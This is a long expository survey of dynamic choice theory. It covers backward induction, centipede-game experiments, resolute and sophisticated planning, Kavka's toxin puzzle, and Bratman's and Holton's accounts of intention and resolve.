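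In one experiment, people played against a computer that often departed from backward induction at the start, and they knew that it was playing a best response to some belief about them. Overall, their choices looked like forward induction. Ghosh (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, ran a new version with 50 participants and different payoffs. These participants also leaned slightly towards the forward induction choice, but mostly explained their strategies by their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer.

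### A planner who has already departed from the plan

The same difficulty can arise for one person. Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money even if they foresee every step. A simple money pump of this kind works on Alex, who still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This time he owns computer A and knows that he will get three offers, each of which ends the series if he accepts it. The first is to pay a dollar to keep A for good, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. If he refuses all three, he keeps A and his dollar.

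Alex reasons backward. He would accept C at the third offer, so he would accept B at the second. He prefers A minus a dollar to B, so he pays at the first offer. But he would see the later offers only if he refused the first, which by his own reasoning would be a mistake. He has little obvious reason to suppose that, after making that mistake, he would go on to choose as his preferences require.

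John Broome and Rabinowicz replied in 1999 that the argument for the centipede game needs only a weaker assumption, that the players trust one another's rationality at the start and keep doing so until someone makes an irrational move. The same reply works for Alex, who never has to predict what he would do after choosing irrationally. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. He would then reach the second offer still trusting his own rationality, expect to take C at the third, and so take B. Foreseeing this, he would prefer to pay the dollar, so refusing the first offer was not rational.

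Rabinowicz had already defended backward induction for games in which the recommended move always ends the game. His defense does not cover Strotz's cake problem, where eating never ends the tree before the last day. To check that 6 units is the right amount, the planner must predict what would happen after eating 9. The game between selves assumes that the next self would eat two thirds of the remainder whatever had been eaten before, and Hammond's expected-utility theorem likewise treats each node as if it were the start of the tree. But a person who has just eaten 9 units has learned something about their appetite, and might keep overeating or cut back.

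What a planner may assume after a departure therefore depends on its cause. If the departure was a slip, the planner can keep the old forecast, but if it reveals a stronger craving, the forecast should be more pessimistic. Alex might also refuse the first offer because he has resolved to refuse all three, and if he has kept that resolution once, he is more likely to keep it again. The repair excludes this case by counting a move as rational only if it serves the preferences Alex would act on at each node.

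### How people play the centipede

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first experiment, with 138 students in seven sessions. Most played about ten games for real money, never meeting the same opponent twice. Some sessions used the four-turn game above, and others used six turns or larger pots. Only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. A first mover who took the 40 cents in every game would have left with $7, including a $3 fee for turning up, and one player left with $75.

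Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, tested highly ranked chess players, who practise reasoning backward. Levitt and colleagues then replicated the field experiment as closely as they could with 206 players at two American chess tournaments. Their two pots started at $4 and $1 and grew to $256 and $64 if nobody stopped in six turns. The student figures come from EconPort's *The Centipede Game*.

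| Experiment | Players | Games that the first mover ended at once |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Students, four turns | 7% |
| | Students, six turns | 1% |
| | Students, larger pots | 15% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Chess players | 69% |
| | Grandmasters only | 100% (26 players) |
| Levitt and colleagues | Chess players | 3.9% |
| | Grandmasters only | 0% (16 players) |

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that a few players are altruists. Selfish players then pass early on, hoping to be taken for altruists or to meet one. To test this idea, they used a game that gave altruists no reason to pass. It began with two equal pots, and each pass made the split more unequal without increasing the total. More than half the games still went past the first move, though they ended soon after. With Mark Fey, they therefore proposed that everyone sometimes makes mistakes,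 less often when a mistake would lose them more money, and that everyone knows this.

The two chess results are harder to reconcile. Palacios-Huerta and Volij attributed the chess players' behavior to their rationality and their confidence that the other players were rational too. In their laboratory sessions, students reached the backward induction outcome ten times as often against chess players as against other students, which is good evidence that people's expectations of their opponent affect how they play.

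Levitt and colleagues tested whether lack of skill was the obstacle. In their "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who leaves the total at 90 can force a win, and the same is true of 80, 70 and so on back to 10. The solution doesn't depend on trusting the opponent. In 57% of the games a player found it by the first key number, 10. When players could add up to 10, which makes the key numbers 1, 12, 23 and so on, only 13% found it on the first move. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Between them they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at its first node, and they never did.

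Failing to stop at once is therefore poor evidence that someone cannot reason backward. Passing was also more profitable, earning first movers $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. The one-in-seven threshold applies to these pots too, and only about a tenth of the games ended on the second turn. Someone who expected almost every opponent to stop would be right to stop, so equally skilled and selfish players could either stop or pass, depending on what they expected of their opponents.

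It is unclear why the two groups of chess players had such different expectations. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player, while those in the later experiment probably guessed it. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing draws or splitting prizes, but this doesn't explain why the earlier group stopped. Expectations also can't explain why 37% of the players who reached the sixth turn passed and gave up a guaranteed $64, so some of them were generous or confused.

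Later work supports the earlier finding of low stopping rates. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments and found that cooperation was frequent except under extreme conditions, and that payoffs were among the strongest influences on it. Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found that a ten-second timer made at most a subtle difference.

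Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, compared planning in advance with choosing as one goes. Each participant played six different six-turn games in three ways: moving turn by turn, stating in advance what they would do at every one of their nodes, or picking only the turn on which they would stop, if any. Game theory treats the three as equivalent. Participants stopped later when they only picked a turn, and the other two methods did not differ significantly in five of the six games.

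Hu and colleagues tested an explanation that starts with a player who chooses at random. If this player decides turn by turn, they stop at the first chance half the time. If they choose once among four options (stopping at one of the three turns or never stopping), they stop at the first chance only a quarter of the time. Others who expect to meet some random players therefore find it safer to wait in the second case. A model that adds small errors to this reasoning fitted the results best. So the method of eliciting a plan can change it, even when the possible outcomes are the same.

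### Trees too large to solve

Chess, unlike centipede games, is too large to solve by backward induction. In the 2026 paper that retells the story of Odysseus, Hammond asks how backward induction applies when a planner can analyse only part of the tree. The planner cuts off the branches that are too complicated and replaces each with a numerical estimate of what a full analysis would have found there. The planner then applies backward induction as before, treating the estimates as outcomes. After each move, the planner drops the branches that are no longer possible, uses the time saved to look further into the rest, and solves the new tree.

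Some chess programs estimate the value of a position by simulating many partly random games from it and averaging the results. In Levitt and colleagues' centipede, if a coin toss settles every choice after the first pass, passing is worth $19 to the first mover. Under exact backward induction, it is worth $2. Passing actually earned $44.85 on average, far from both figures, but the crude estimate is the better guide because it doesn't depend on opponents always taking.

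Hammond's argument for maximising expected utility extends to these simplified trees, but it does not ensure that the estimates in them are good. The sailors who had never heard of the Sirens chose correctly according to their own tree, but died because it left the Sirens out. Hammond therefore recommends that planners allow for the likelihood of revising their tree, which gives them a reason to value flexibility.

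A planner who looks further ahead may abandon a plan even though nothing has happened except further thought. Hammond does not call this inconsistent, because on his account only actual choices count. Even on the ordinary definition, this change of plan is more like stopping the tablets after a blood test than giving in to a craving, because the planner's aims are unchanged and the estimate has improved.

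Hammond uses a chess game to show the harm in failing to revise a plan. While playing the program Deep Fritz in 2006, the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked a checkmate in one move. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. In Hammond's interpretation, Kramnik had become so attached to the plan that he no longer saw the position in front of him.

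## Resolute choice: carrying out a plan one no longer prefers

A resolute planner reconsiders the options at some node, sees that another would be better if the choice had only just come up, and carries out the plan anyway. Kramnik, by contrast, missed the checkmate because he had stopped looking at the position afresh. McClennen argued in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that resolute choice can be rational, and he began by splitting rational planning into four conditions.

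### McClennen's four conditions

Lotito explains the conditions as follows:

- **Simple reduction** applies to people who choose once and leave the rest to chance. They should rank plans exactly as they rank the gambles that the plans amount to.
- **Agreement between tree and table** applies to people who choose several times. Suppose a machine would carry out any plan from start to finish at the press of a button, which turns the tree into a single choice from a table of plans. The person should pick the same plan with or without the machine.
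- **Dynamic consistency** requires the person, at each node, to accept whatever continues a plan they accepted at the start, and nothing else.
- **Separability** requires the person, at each node, to accept whatever they would accept if the tree began there.

A sophisticated Rhoda violates the reduction condition, which combines simple reduction and agreement. Dynamic consistency and separability can require different choices at a node, because dynamic consistency ties the choice to the original plan, while separability ties it to what she would choose if the decision began there.

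McClennen's main example adds an option to the ticket holder's problem. Before the draw, the holder can give up the later choice in return for $2,401 on tickets 1 to 34 and $1 on all the others. This pays a dollar more than planning to take the sure $2,400, whichever ticket is drawn, but the holder still prefers the plan to gamble.

| Planner | What happens | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble, then takes the sure $2,400 | Dynamic consistency |
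| Sophisticated | Takes the $2,401 option before the draw | Agreement between tree and table |
| Resolute | Plans to gamble and gambles | Separability |

The naive planner ends up with a dollar less than the $2,401 option would have paid, whatever the ticket. The sophisticated planner avoids that loss, but would have chosen the gamble if the machine had been available to carry it out. Only the resolute planner carries out the plan that all three ranked first. Resoluteness works the same way for Rhoda, who has no incentive to drop the safe plan if she evaluates her options at the node as parts of the whole plan.

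### Doing better by one's own lights

McClennen's argument for resoluteness is pragmatic. A sophisticated planner who expects to stray has to accept a worse plan or give something up for a precommitment device. The addict who does so ends with 6 or 8, while the resolute addict ends with 10 and needs no device. Resoluteness never does worse by the ranking held at the start, because a resolute planner can carry out any plan in the tree, including every plan open to a sophisticated one.

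According to *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, McClennen saw an advantage in resolution when the person judges its outcome, at every point in time, to be at least as good as what sophisticated planning would have brought. The starting ranking alone therefore did not settle the matter for him. The coffee break meets this test because the viewer prefers one episode to none throughout. The addict's case may not, since someone with a craving might prefer never having started to having to stop.

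Whether the resolute ticket holder passes depends on what a sophisticated holder would have done instead. If the sophisticated holder would have paid a small fee for a device that forces the gamble, the resolute holder gets the same gamble without the fee and is better off whatever happens. But if the sophisticated holder would have taken the $2,401 option, the resolute holder does worse after the draw. With one of tickets 35 to 100, they get nothing instead of a dollar. With one of tickets 1 to 34, they face a gamble that, starting afresh, they like less than a sure $2,401. Either way, they would then rather have taken the $2,401 option. McClennen can answer that a resolute person does not start afresh, but that answer assumes the rejection of separability that the argument was meant to support. His case is therefore much stronger against paying for devices than against sophisticated planning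 in general.

McClennen described resoluteness as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Ainslie's bargaining selves respond only to what can still happen, so they keep separability, and their cooperation breaks down at a choice they know is the last in a series. McClennen's selves would cooperate even on that last choice.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* questions whether the later self is party to any bargain. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the terms, like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour, hoping for help in return, has harvested the rest of his field unasked. If they are one agent, that agent has changed their mind, and holding them to the old terms is like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help. The bargain needs selves close enough for the later one to treat the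 resolution as its own, yet separate enough that its new preferences do not replace the old ones. This objection is serious in the coffee-break case but matters less for the ticket holder, who could have stated both rankings before the draw and did not change their mind about either.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) poses the hardest problem for resolute choice. An eccentric billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and if it is present, the money is in the person's bank account by ten in the morning. The person may then decide not to drink and still keep the money. The contract forbids outside incentives and tricks, such as signing away one's fortune to a hated political party if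 one fails to drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. Most people would accept a day's illness for that money. But the person knows that by the afternoon drinking will bring nothing except the illness, and so expects not to drink. Someone who expects not to drink does not intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink either.

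Kavka thought that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act, so nobody can form one at midnight by willpower alone. He also thought that reasons to intend an act can differ from reasons to do it. Here the person has a reason to intend to drink, the million dollars, but no reason to drink.

Suppose the money is worth 100 and the illness is worth −1. Someone who never forms the intention gets 0, and someone who forms it and then drinks gets 99. Forming it and then not drinking would be worth 100, but nobody can adopt that as a plan. A sophisticated planner foresees not drinking, so can't form the intention and gets 0. A resolute planner adopts the plan worth 99 and drinks. Drinking is harder to accept than the ticket holder's gamble, which at least might pay $2,500.

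### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended drinking the toxin with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. The first farmer would have gained from sincerely assuring his neighbour that he would return the help, but he can only do so if he believes he will have good reason to keep his word.

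Gauthier concluded that we should assess the rationality of ways of deliberating, rather than of each act on its own. The best way of deliberating is the one that makes a person's life go best, counting the options it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. Someone who has made a commitment should ask whether keeping it will leave them better off than if they had never made it. If so, they should consider only options compatible with the commitment. The toxin drinker gets 99 by keeping the commitment and would have had 0 without making it, so they should drink, even though breaking the commitment would bring 100.

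This rule doesn't bind people to every plan they make. If the toxin turned out to cause permanent damage worth 150, drinking it would leave the person worse off than never having made the commitment, so they could abandon the plan. The rule also prevents people from sincerely making many threats, because carrying out a threat that has failed often leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had kept quiet.

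Gauthier defended drinking the toxin with a comparison. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of intention, that the person had let someone strap them to a couch before midnight with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouth. An uncomfortable night and a day's illness would be worth it for $1 million. Deciding to drink achieves the same with less discomfort, so Gauthier thought it must be rational too. But the person on the couch never chooses to swallow the toxin. The comparison shows that binding oneself is worthwhile, which nobody disputes, but not whether an unbound person should drink.

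Most philosophers have not followed him. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters, and Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for people who find drinking plainly irrational, the puzzle counts against any theory that recommends drinking.

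The main objection is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In Derek Parfit's example, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and starts begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber leaves. Taking the drug was a good decision, but that doesn't make what Moe said under its influence rational. In the same way, becoming someone who would drink the toxin could be worthwhile even if drinking it isn't rational.

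Gauthier accepted that this position is consistent but objected that it makes good reasoning defeat its own purpose, since a rational person has to get around their own rationality to win the million. He thought a theory without that feature was better, if one was available. The central disagreement is over whether rationality applies first to acts or to ways of deciding. The toxin puzzle can't settle this, because each side's verdict on drinking the toxin follows from its answer to that question.

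Parfit (2001) pointed out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while breaking promises whenever that was advantageous. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence. Kavka's scanner rules out pretence, but not naivety. A naive planner who hasn't noticed that there will be no reason to drink could sincerely intend to, collect the million and then drop the plan, ending with 100. If results alone decided which way of planning is rational, this would favour the naive planner.

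### Whether success is enough

Verbeek argues in *Justifying Rational Choice* that success cannot show that a way of planning is rational. A sensible gamble can lose and a foolish one can win, so a single result proves little about the method behind it. Similarly, good methods of inquiry aim at truth but sometimes miss it, and a careless guess can be right. He thinks that methods of planning likewise aim at success without guaranteeing it, and that a rational planner needs a justified belief that the method will succeed.

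Gauthier had rejected this parallel because people can see that a belief would make their lives go better and still think it unsupported, but they cannot see that an act will serve them better and still think it poorly supported. Verbeek replies that this compares different things, since truth plays the role for belief that success plays for action, and nobody can recognise a belief as true and still reject it.

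His cases are more persuasive than the parallel because he describes people with the same pattern of preferences who should plan differently. One of them wants to minimise regret, meaning the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got. She can take lottery B now, or wait and choose between A and C. Each lottery's prize depends on which of three events happens, and she has no idea how likely each is.

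| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

At the start A is best, so she plans to wait and choose A. Once B is gone, C has less regret than A. Verbeek holds that she should still choose A, because her standard counts the options she could have had, and B was one of them. Success can't explain this verdict, because her pairwise preferences are circular. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no lottery is best overall.

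Verbeek thinks the potential addict should be sophisticated, because resisting would take more willpower than the addict can expect to have. His third case, borrowed from Gauthier, is Mark, a boy who finds girls revolting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark could resolve to keep away from girls, or enrol in an all-male military school that he would hate. Verbeek thinks he should do neither and let his preferences change. The case also causes trouble for McClennen's test, because it shows that agreement between the selves isn't enough to justify being resolute. If the older Mark would also rather stay at his local school without girlfriends than go to the military school, both selves prefer the resolute plan to the sophisticated one, yet it seems silly for Mark to keep his resolution.

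### Acting against a present preference

Critics also doubt that anyone can choose against what they prefer overall. The example of the resolute addict raised this problem, since a resolution that matters to the addict should be counted in the value of stopping. Kavka allows that a person who takes pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves can win the million, but only because that pride gives them a reason to drink the toxin.

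The ticket holder has a better answer. "Preference" can mean what the holder would choose if the tree began at the node, or what the holder chooses there with the whole plan in view. Machina includes the blank tickets in the calculation, so his planner never acts against a preference in the second sense. Lotito considers Machina's approach and McClennen's substantially the same. In this version resoluteness is coherent, and the remaining question is whether past risks should count. The toxin drinker cannot use this answer so easily, because no past risk gives drinking any value and the only reason to drink is the earlier intention.

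Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, raises a different problem. A theory of rational choice should both assess conduct and guide it, and he argues that resoluteness looks compelling from one perspective but would have to guide people from another. Someone considering the whole coffee break can see that watching one episode is better than watching none. But the person who has to switch off the screen has just finished the first episode and wants another. A defender can reply that this person still remembers the plan and the reasons for it. That reply works well for Rhoda, who can repeat her original calculation at the node and get the same answer, but badly for the viewer, whose ranking of the outcomes has changed.

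Resoluteness does have the advantage of keeping actions consistent with plans. Schwarz considers the principle that if a plan is rational to choose, it is rational to implement. A plan is rational to choose if a person could rationally pick it from a list of whole plans, and rational to implement if they could rationally do what it says at each point. A sophisticated Rhoda violates the principle, because she would pick the safe plan from such a list but would not carry it out.

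The principle also seems to favour drinking the toxin, since the plan to drink is the best one available. But the billionaire pays for having the plan, whatever the person then does. Verbeek similarly points out that resoluteness is profitable in this case because the billionaire rewards the method itself as well as the choices it recommends. One can reasonably accept the principle for ordinary decision trees, where only acts and chance determine the outcome, and set the toxin case aside.

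### Temptation and stable preferences

People can need resolve even when their preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At the top he would have $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would much rather have stayed at 0.

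Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but they disagree about whether one should drink the toxin. A resolution to stop at a low setting serves concerns that the self-torturer has all along. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs one, because he only has to stop soon enough, and it matters little whether he chose the stopping point beforehand.

Hume's farmers also have stable preferences. Each ranks the possible outcomes the same way before and after the first harvest, so there is a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that temptation removes this standard. After the first episode, the viewer prefers a way of deliberating that allows a second. Under Gauthier's rule, the viewer should keep a resolution to watch only one, because one is better than none, but should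 not resolve at the start to watch two, because at that point two is worse than none. The rule therefore gives priority to the earlier preferences, and a viewer who now prefers two episodes has no reason to accept that.

Gauthier himself had doubts by 1997. He suggested that people cooperate with others partly because they see them as ends in themselves, and that they don't see their own past selves that way. He proposed a different rule for temptation, based on what he called vanishing-point preferences. The viewer wants a second episode today but still wants to stop at one on later days. Someone who acted on these distant preferences every day would do much better than someone who always gave in. But the viewer would do better still, by today's preferences, with a rule that made an exception for today, and nothing in those preferences rules out such an exception.

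The paper suggests that tempted people are often confused about what they want. If the viewer's deeper desires favour watching only one episode all along, stopping serves those desires in the ordinary way and needs no special theory of resolve. Sometimes the later preference has the better claim. If a woman who resolved to give birth without an epidural asks for one in labour, her request may be the better guide to what she cares about.

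Resolve does help when a person's desires don't settle how to rank the options. Suppose the viewer's desires support the initial ranking and the ranking held during temptation equally well, and both rankings put one episode above none. Sticking to either ranking would then keep the viewer from refusing even the first episode for fear of a second. Kay's holiday policy works in much the same way, since a past choice settles something that her preferences do not.

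### Computing a plan that later selves will accept

Giving up separability also makes planning harder, because a planner who can't rely on backward induction may have to compare every complete plan. With five rounds of a two-way choice, each followed by a coin toss, there are more than two billion plans.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, proposed a shortcut based on cooperation between selves. His starting point is a version of Ellsberg's urn with a coin toss. With the earlier urn, which holds 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 black ones out of 90, a worst-case chooser faces these options:

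| Option | What it pays | Worst-case value when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | $1, plus $100 for heads and black or for tails and yellow | 34.3 |
| Wait, then bet on red | $100 for red | 33.3 |
| Wait, then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails | $2, plus $100 for a win | 18.7 |

Committing now gives a chance of exactly one in three of winning the $100, because any shortage of black balls means more yellow ones. A sophisticated chooser knows that they would bet on red after the toss, so they commit now. But waiting and then betting on black or yellow would have paid a dollar more in every case. That plan is worth 35.3 before the toss. After the toss the hedge between black and yellow is gone, and to carry out the plan the chooser has to accept a bet worth 18.7 instead of one worth 33.3.

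Jaffray's procedure assigns probabilities to the events and uses ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain, then repeats this for several sets of probabilities. If every event gets a positive probability, no alternative can beat any of these plans in every case. The planner then deletes every branch that belongs to none of these plans. In the urn example, this removes the option to commit now.

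The planner could stop there and let each self choose for itself within the smaller tree, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice. This protects against money pumps and against paying to avoid information. However, even if each self's choice is defensible, the combined choices can be worse in every case than another plan, much as Sally could defend each of her refusals in Elga's example.

To prevent this, the rest of the procedure works backward through packages of choices. Suppose chance will lead to one of two later nodes. The self at each node has a favourite continuation, which belongs to a complete plan that already passed the test. The opening self may not freely combine the two favourites but must choose one of the complete plans, which gives one later self its first choice and may leave the other with something less.

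This is a weaker kind of resoluteness than carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. In the urn example both later selves favour red, so the packages never include the plan worth 35.3, which the opening self likes most. The chooser bets on red after at least one result of the coin toss. Such a plan is easier to keep because it gives the opening self less of what it wanted.

Jaffray also doubted that later selves would accept unlimited sacrifices. In a second version of the procedure, each self rejects a continuation if it falls short of the best one that self could enforce by more than a fixed tolerance. The plan to bet on black after heads would need a tolerance of at least 14.7. If every remaining plan would require some self to give up more than the tolerance, the procedure returns no plan, and cooperation has failed at that tolerance.

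## Intentions and when to reconsider them

A resolute planner weighs the options again at a later node and then carries out the plan anyway. More often, people carry out a plan without reconsidering it. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that this is usually rational, and that much of the value of planning depends on it.

### What an intention does

Suppose someone decides in March to spend August in Lisbon. That settles the question, so they stop comparing Lisbon with other places and start thinking about means, such as flights and somewhere to stay. They turn down an August course at home without asking how good it is, because it conflicts with the plan. They don't reconsider the decision unless something gives them cause.

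These are the main roles of an intention in Bratman's theory. Wishes work differently. Bratman (2017) points out in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that people often have aims they know they cannot all achieve. Someone can want to spend August in Lisbon and also want to spend it at home, but cannot sensibly intend both.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people need stable intentions because they have limited capacity for thinking and need to coordinate. Suppose rethinking a planned trip takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of value and has a 5% chance of turning up a plan worth 10 units more. The expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the effort, so it is better to keep the plan. If the airline goes bankrupt and the chance rises to 20%, the expected gain is 2 and rethinking becomes worthwhile. But working out whether to rethink also takes effort,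 so people mostly rely on habits. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's aims in general, and defends a particular failure to reconsider on the ground that it came from a good habit.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" when they follow a generally useful rule even though they can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman tries to avoid the same charge by holding that someone who has reconsidered, and now ranks another option higher, should normally take it.

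### Bold and cautious agents

Software that has to act while its surroundings change faces the same trade-off. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed that such a program should ignore options that conflict with its current goals, unless one looks important enough to trigger an override. Pollack and Marc Ringuette then built a test environment called Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and vanish at a rate the experimenter sets.

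In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished one plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast because they noticed sooner that a plan was out of date.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a similar comparison in a richer version, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and build stockpiles. The experiment ran every combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its lead grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Ignoring options saved little in a slow world,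 where there was time to think about everything, while in a very fast one the agent completed few tasks, so each missed opportunity mattered more.

These results support Bratman's claim that the benefits of commitment can outweigh its drawbacks, though by how much depends on how fast circumstances change. They don't apply to temptation, because the agents' goals stayed the same.

### The no-regret condition

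In Bratman's *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), a diner who likes wine but wants to work after dinner has a policy of drinking only one glass. Midway through dinner, the diner values having a second glass, just this once, more highly than stopping at one. Because the diner has already reconsidered, a habit of leaving plans alone no longer helps. There is still a presumption in favour of the policy, but the diner's present ranking would normally override it.

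Bratman's answer is to look ahead to the end of the evening. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), his no-regret condition is that at the plan's end you will be glad if you stuck with the resolution and will regret it if you didn't. When both are true, the ranking in favour of the second glass can lose its usual authority. Future regret matters because a planner normally identifies with how they will see things later.

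The toxin puzzle turns out differently. By the time of drinking, the million dollars is either in the bank or not, and drinking brings only illness. A person who drank would not be glad of it the next day, and one who declined would have nothing to regret. Bratman can therefore tell the diner to hold firm without telling anyone to drink the toxin. The same test gives less help with two earlier cases:

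| Case | If the person keeps to the plan | If the person abandons it | Is the plan supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One glass of wine | Glad to have worked | Regrets the second glass | Yes |
| The toxin | Ill for nothing | No regret | No |
| The potential addict, at the craving node | Perhaps glad to have stopped | May go on preferring the drug | Only if the craving passes |
| The ticket holder, offered a sure $2,400 | Glad if the gamble wins, sorry if it loses | Has $2,400, and at most $100 to regret | Not clearly |

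The condition therefore suits temptations that pass, but offers little to a defender of resolute choice under risk. It also relies on a forecast that temptation can distort. Schwenkler observes in *How Temptation Works* that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them very happy, and that sometimes they are right.

### Governing one's own life over time

Bratman's 2005 essay also gives an argument that does not depend on regret. The one-glass policy organises many evenings, while the diner's preference for a second glass "just this once" concerns a single choice. Bratman thinks attitudes that hold a person's life together over time have a better claim to represent where that person stands, so the policy can outrank the momentary preference.

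By 2017 Bratman thought that a person's past resolution and present evaluation were not enough to explain why the person should follow the resolution. For example, a guest might resolve to have one drink at a party and then come to favour several. Having several would break the connection between the guest's plans and actions, but stopping at one would mean acting against the guest's present evaluation. Either way, the guest does not clearly govern their own conduct over time. To solve this, Bratman supposes that the guest also cares about governing it. This concern counts in favour of stopping, and if it is strong enough, the guest comes to favour stopping now.

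Bratman here accepts one side of the dilemma that faced the resolute addict. The resolution matters to the guest, which raises the value of keeping it. Bratman's theory explains how plans can put pressure on present preferences without requiring anyone to act against an overall preference. He rejects McClennen's idea of a bargain between selves, because the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts and can't respond if the later one breaks the deal. The selves are more like generations of builders working on one cathedral.

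The same concern applies when there is no temptation. In an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't rank the two options. If he decides to stay and later switches, each choice is defensible on its own, but Bratman thinks he governs his life less well than if he had kept to his first choice.

Bratman accepts that a concern of this kind can be outweighed. It is also less selective than the no-regret condition, since someone who somehow intended to drink the toxin, and cared enough about following through, would seem to have a reason to drink it.

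### Leaving the question closed

Richard Holton gives the other main account of resolve in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. He thinks the diner has already gone wrong by reconsidering. His example is Homer, who resolves to run every morning. When the alarm goes off on Saturday, the bed is comfortable, the week has been tiring, and Homer starts to doubt that he wants to be a runner at all.

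Temptation often changes what people want and also what they think best, and Holton calls the second change judgement shift. It happens partly because they expect to give in and would rather see their choice as sensible than stupid. If Homer thinks it over in bed, he will sincerely conclude that he should stay there, and running would then mean acting against his own judgement. So he should get up without reopening the question. For Holton, willpower is the effort of refusing to reconsider, and weakness of will is being too ready to do so. A resolution combines an intention to act with a second intention not to let the first be deflected.

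The philosopher Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts someone to drop the first intention will also tempt them to drop the second. A strong wish to see the next episode is also a reason to reconsider the resolution to switch off. She replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, based on wanting to be someone who carries out their plans. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too, and that people who never depart from a plan are not especially effective. An athlete who sticks rigidly to a training schedule is likely to get injured. Bruxvoort thinks the most rational defence is to develop a character that the temptation doesn't affect.

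Homer also needs some flexibility, since he shouldn't run on an injured ankle. Schwenkler points out that it isn't always easy to tell good excuses from bad ones in a warm bed. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, offers the rule of thumb that one shouldn't reconsider a resolution because of the very circumstances it was meant to guard against. A comfortable bed is one of these, but an injury is not. The rule is sensible, although it leaves Homer to decide whether being unusually tired counts.

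### Can a resolution be a reason?

Many philosophers resist the simpler view that Homer should run because he resolved to, citing the bootstrapping problem. If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could make a foolish act rational just by deciding on it. John Broome considers an act that someone has no reason either for or against. If they happened to decide on it, the balance of reasons would then favour it, and it would become what they ought to do.

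Bratman avoids the problem by holding that a prior intention places a burden of proof on anyone who would change it, but is not a further reason to carry it out. Holton avoids it by having the person not reconsider the question, so the resolution is never weighed as a reason. Ruth Chang allows people to create reasons by an act of will, but only when their other reasons do not settle the choice, as with Sartre's young man.

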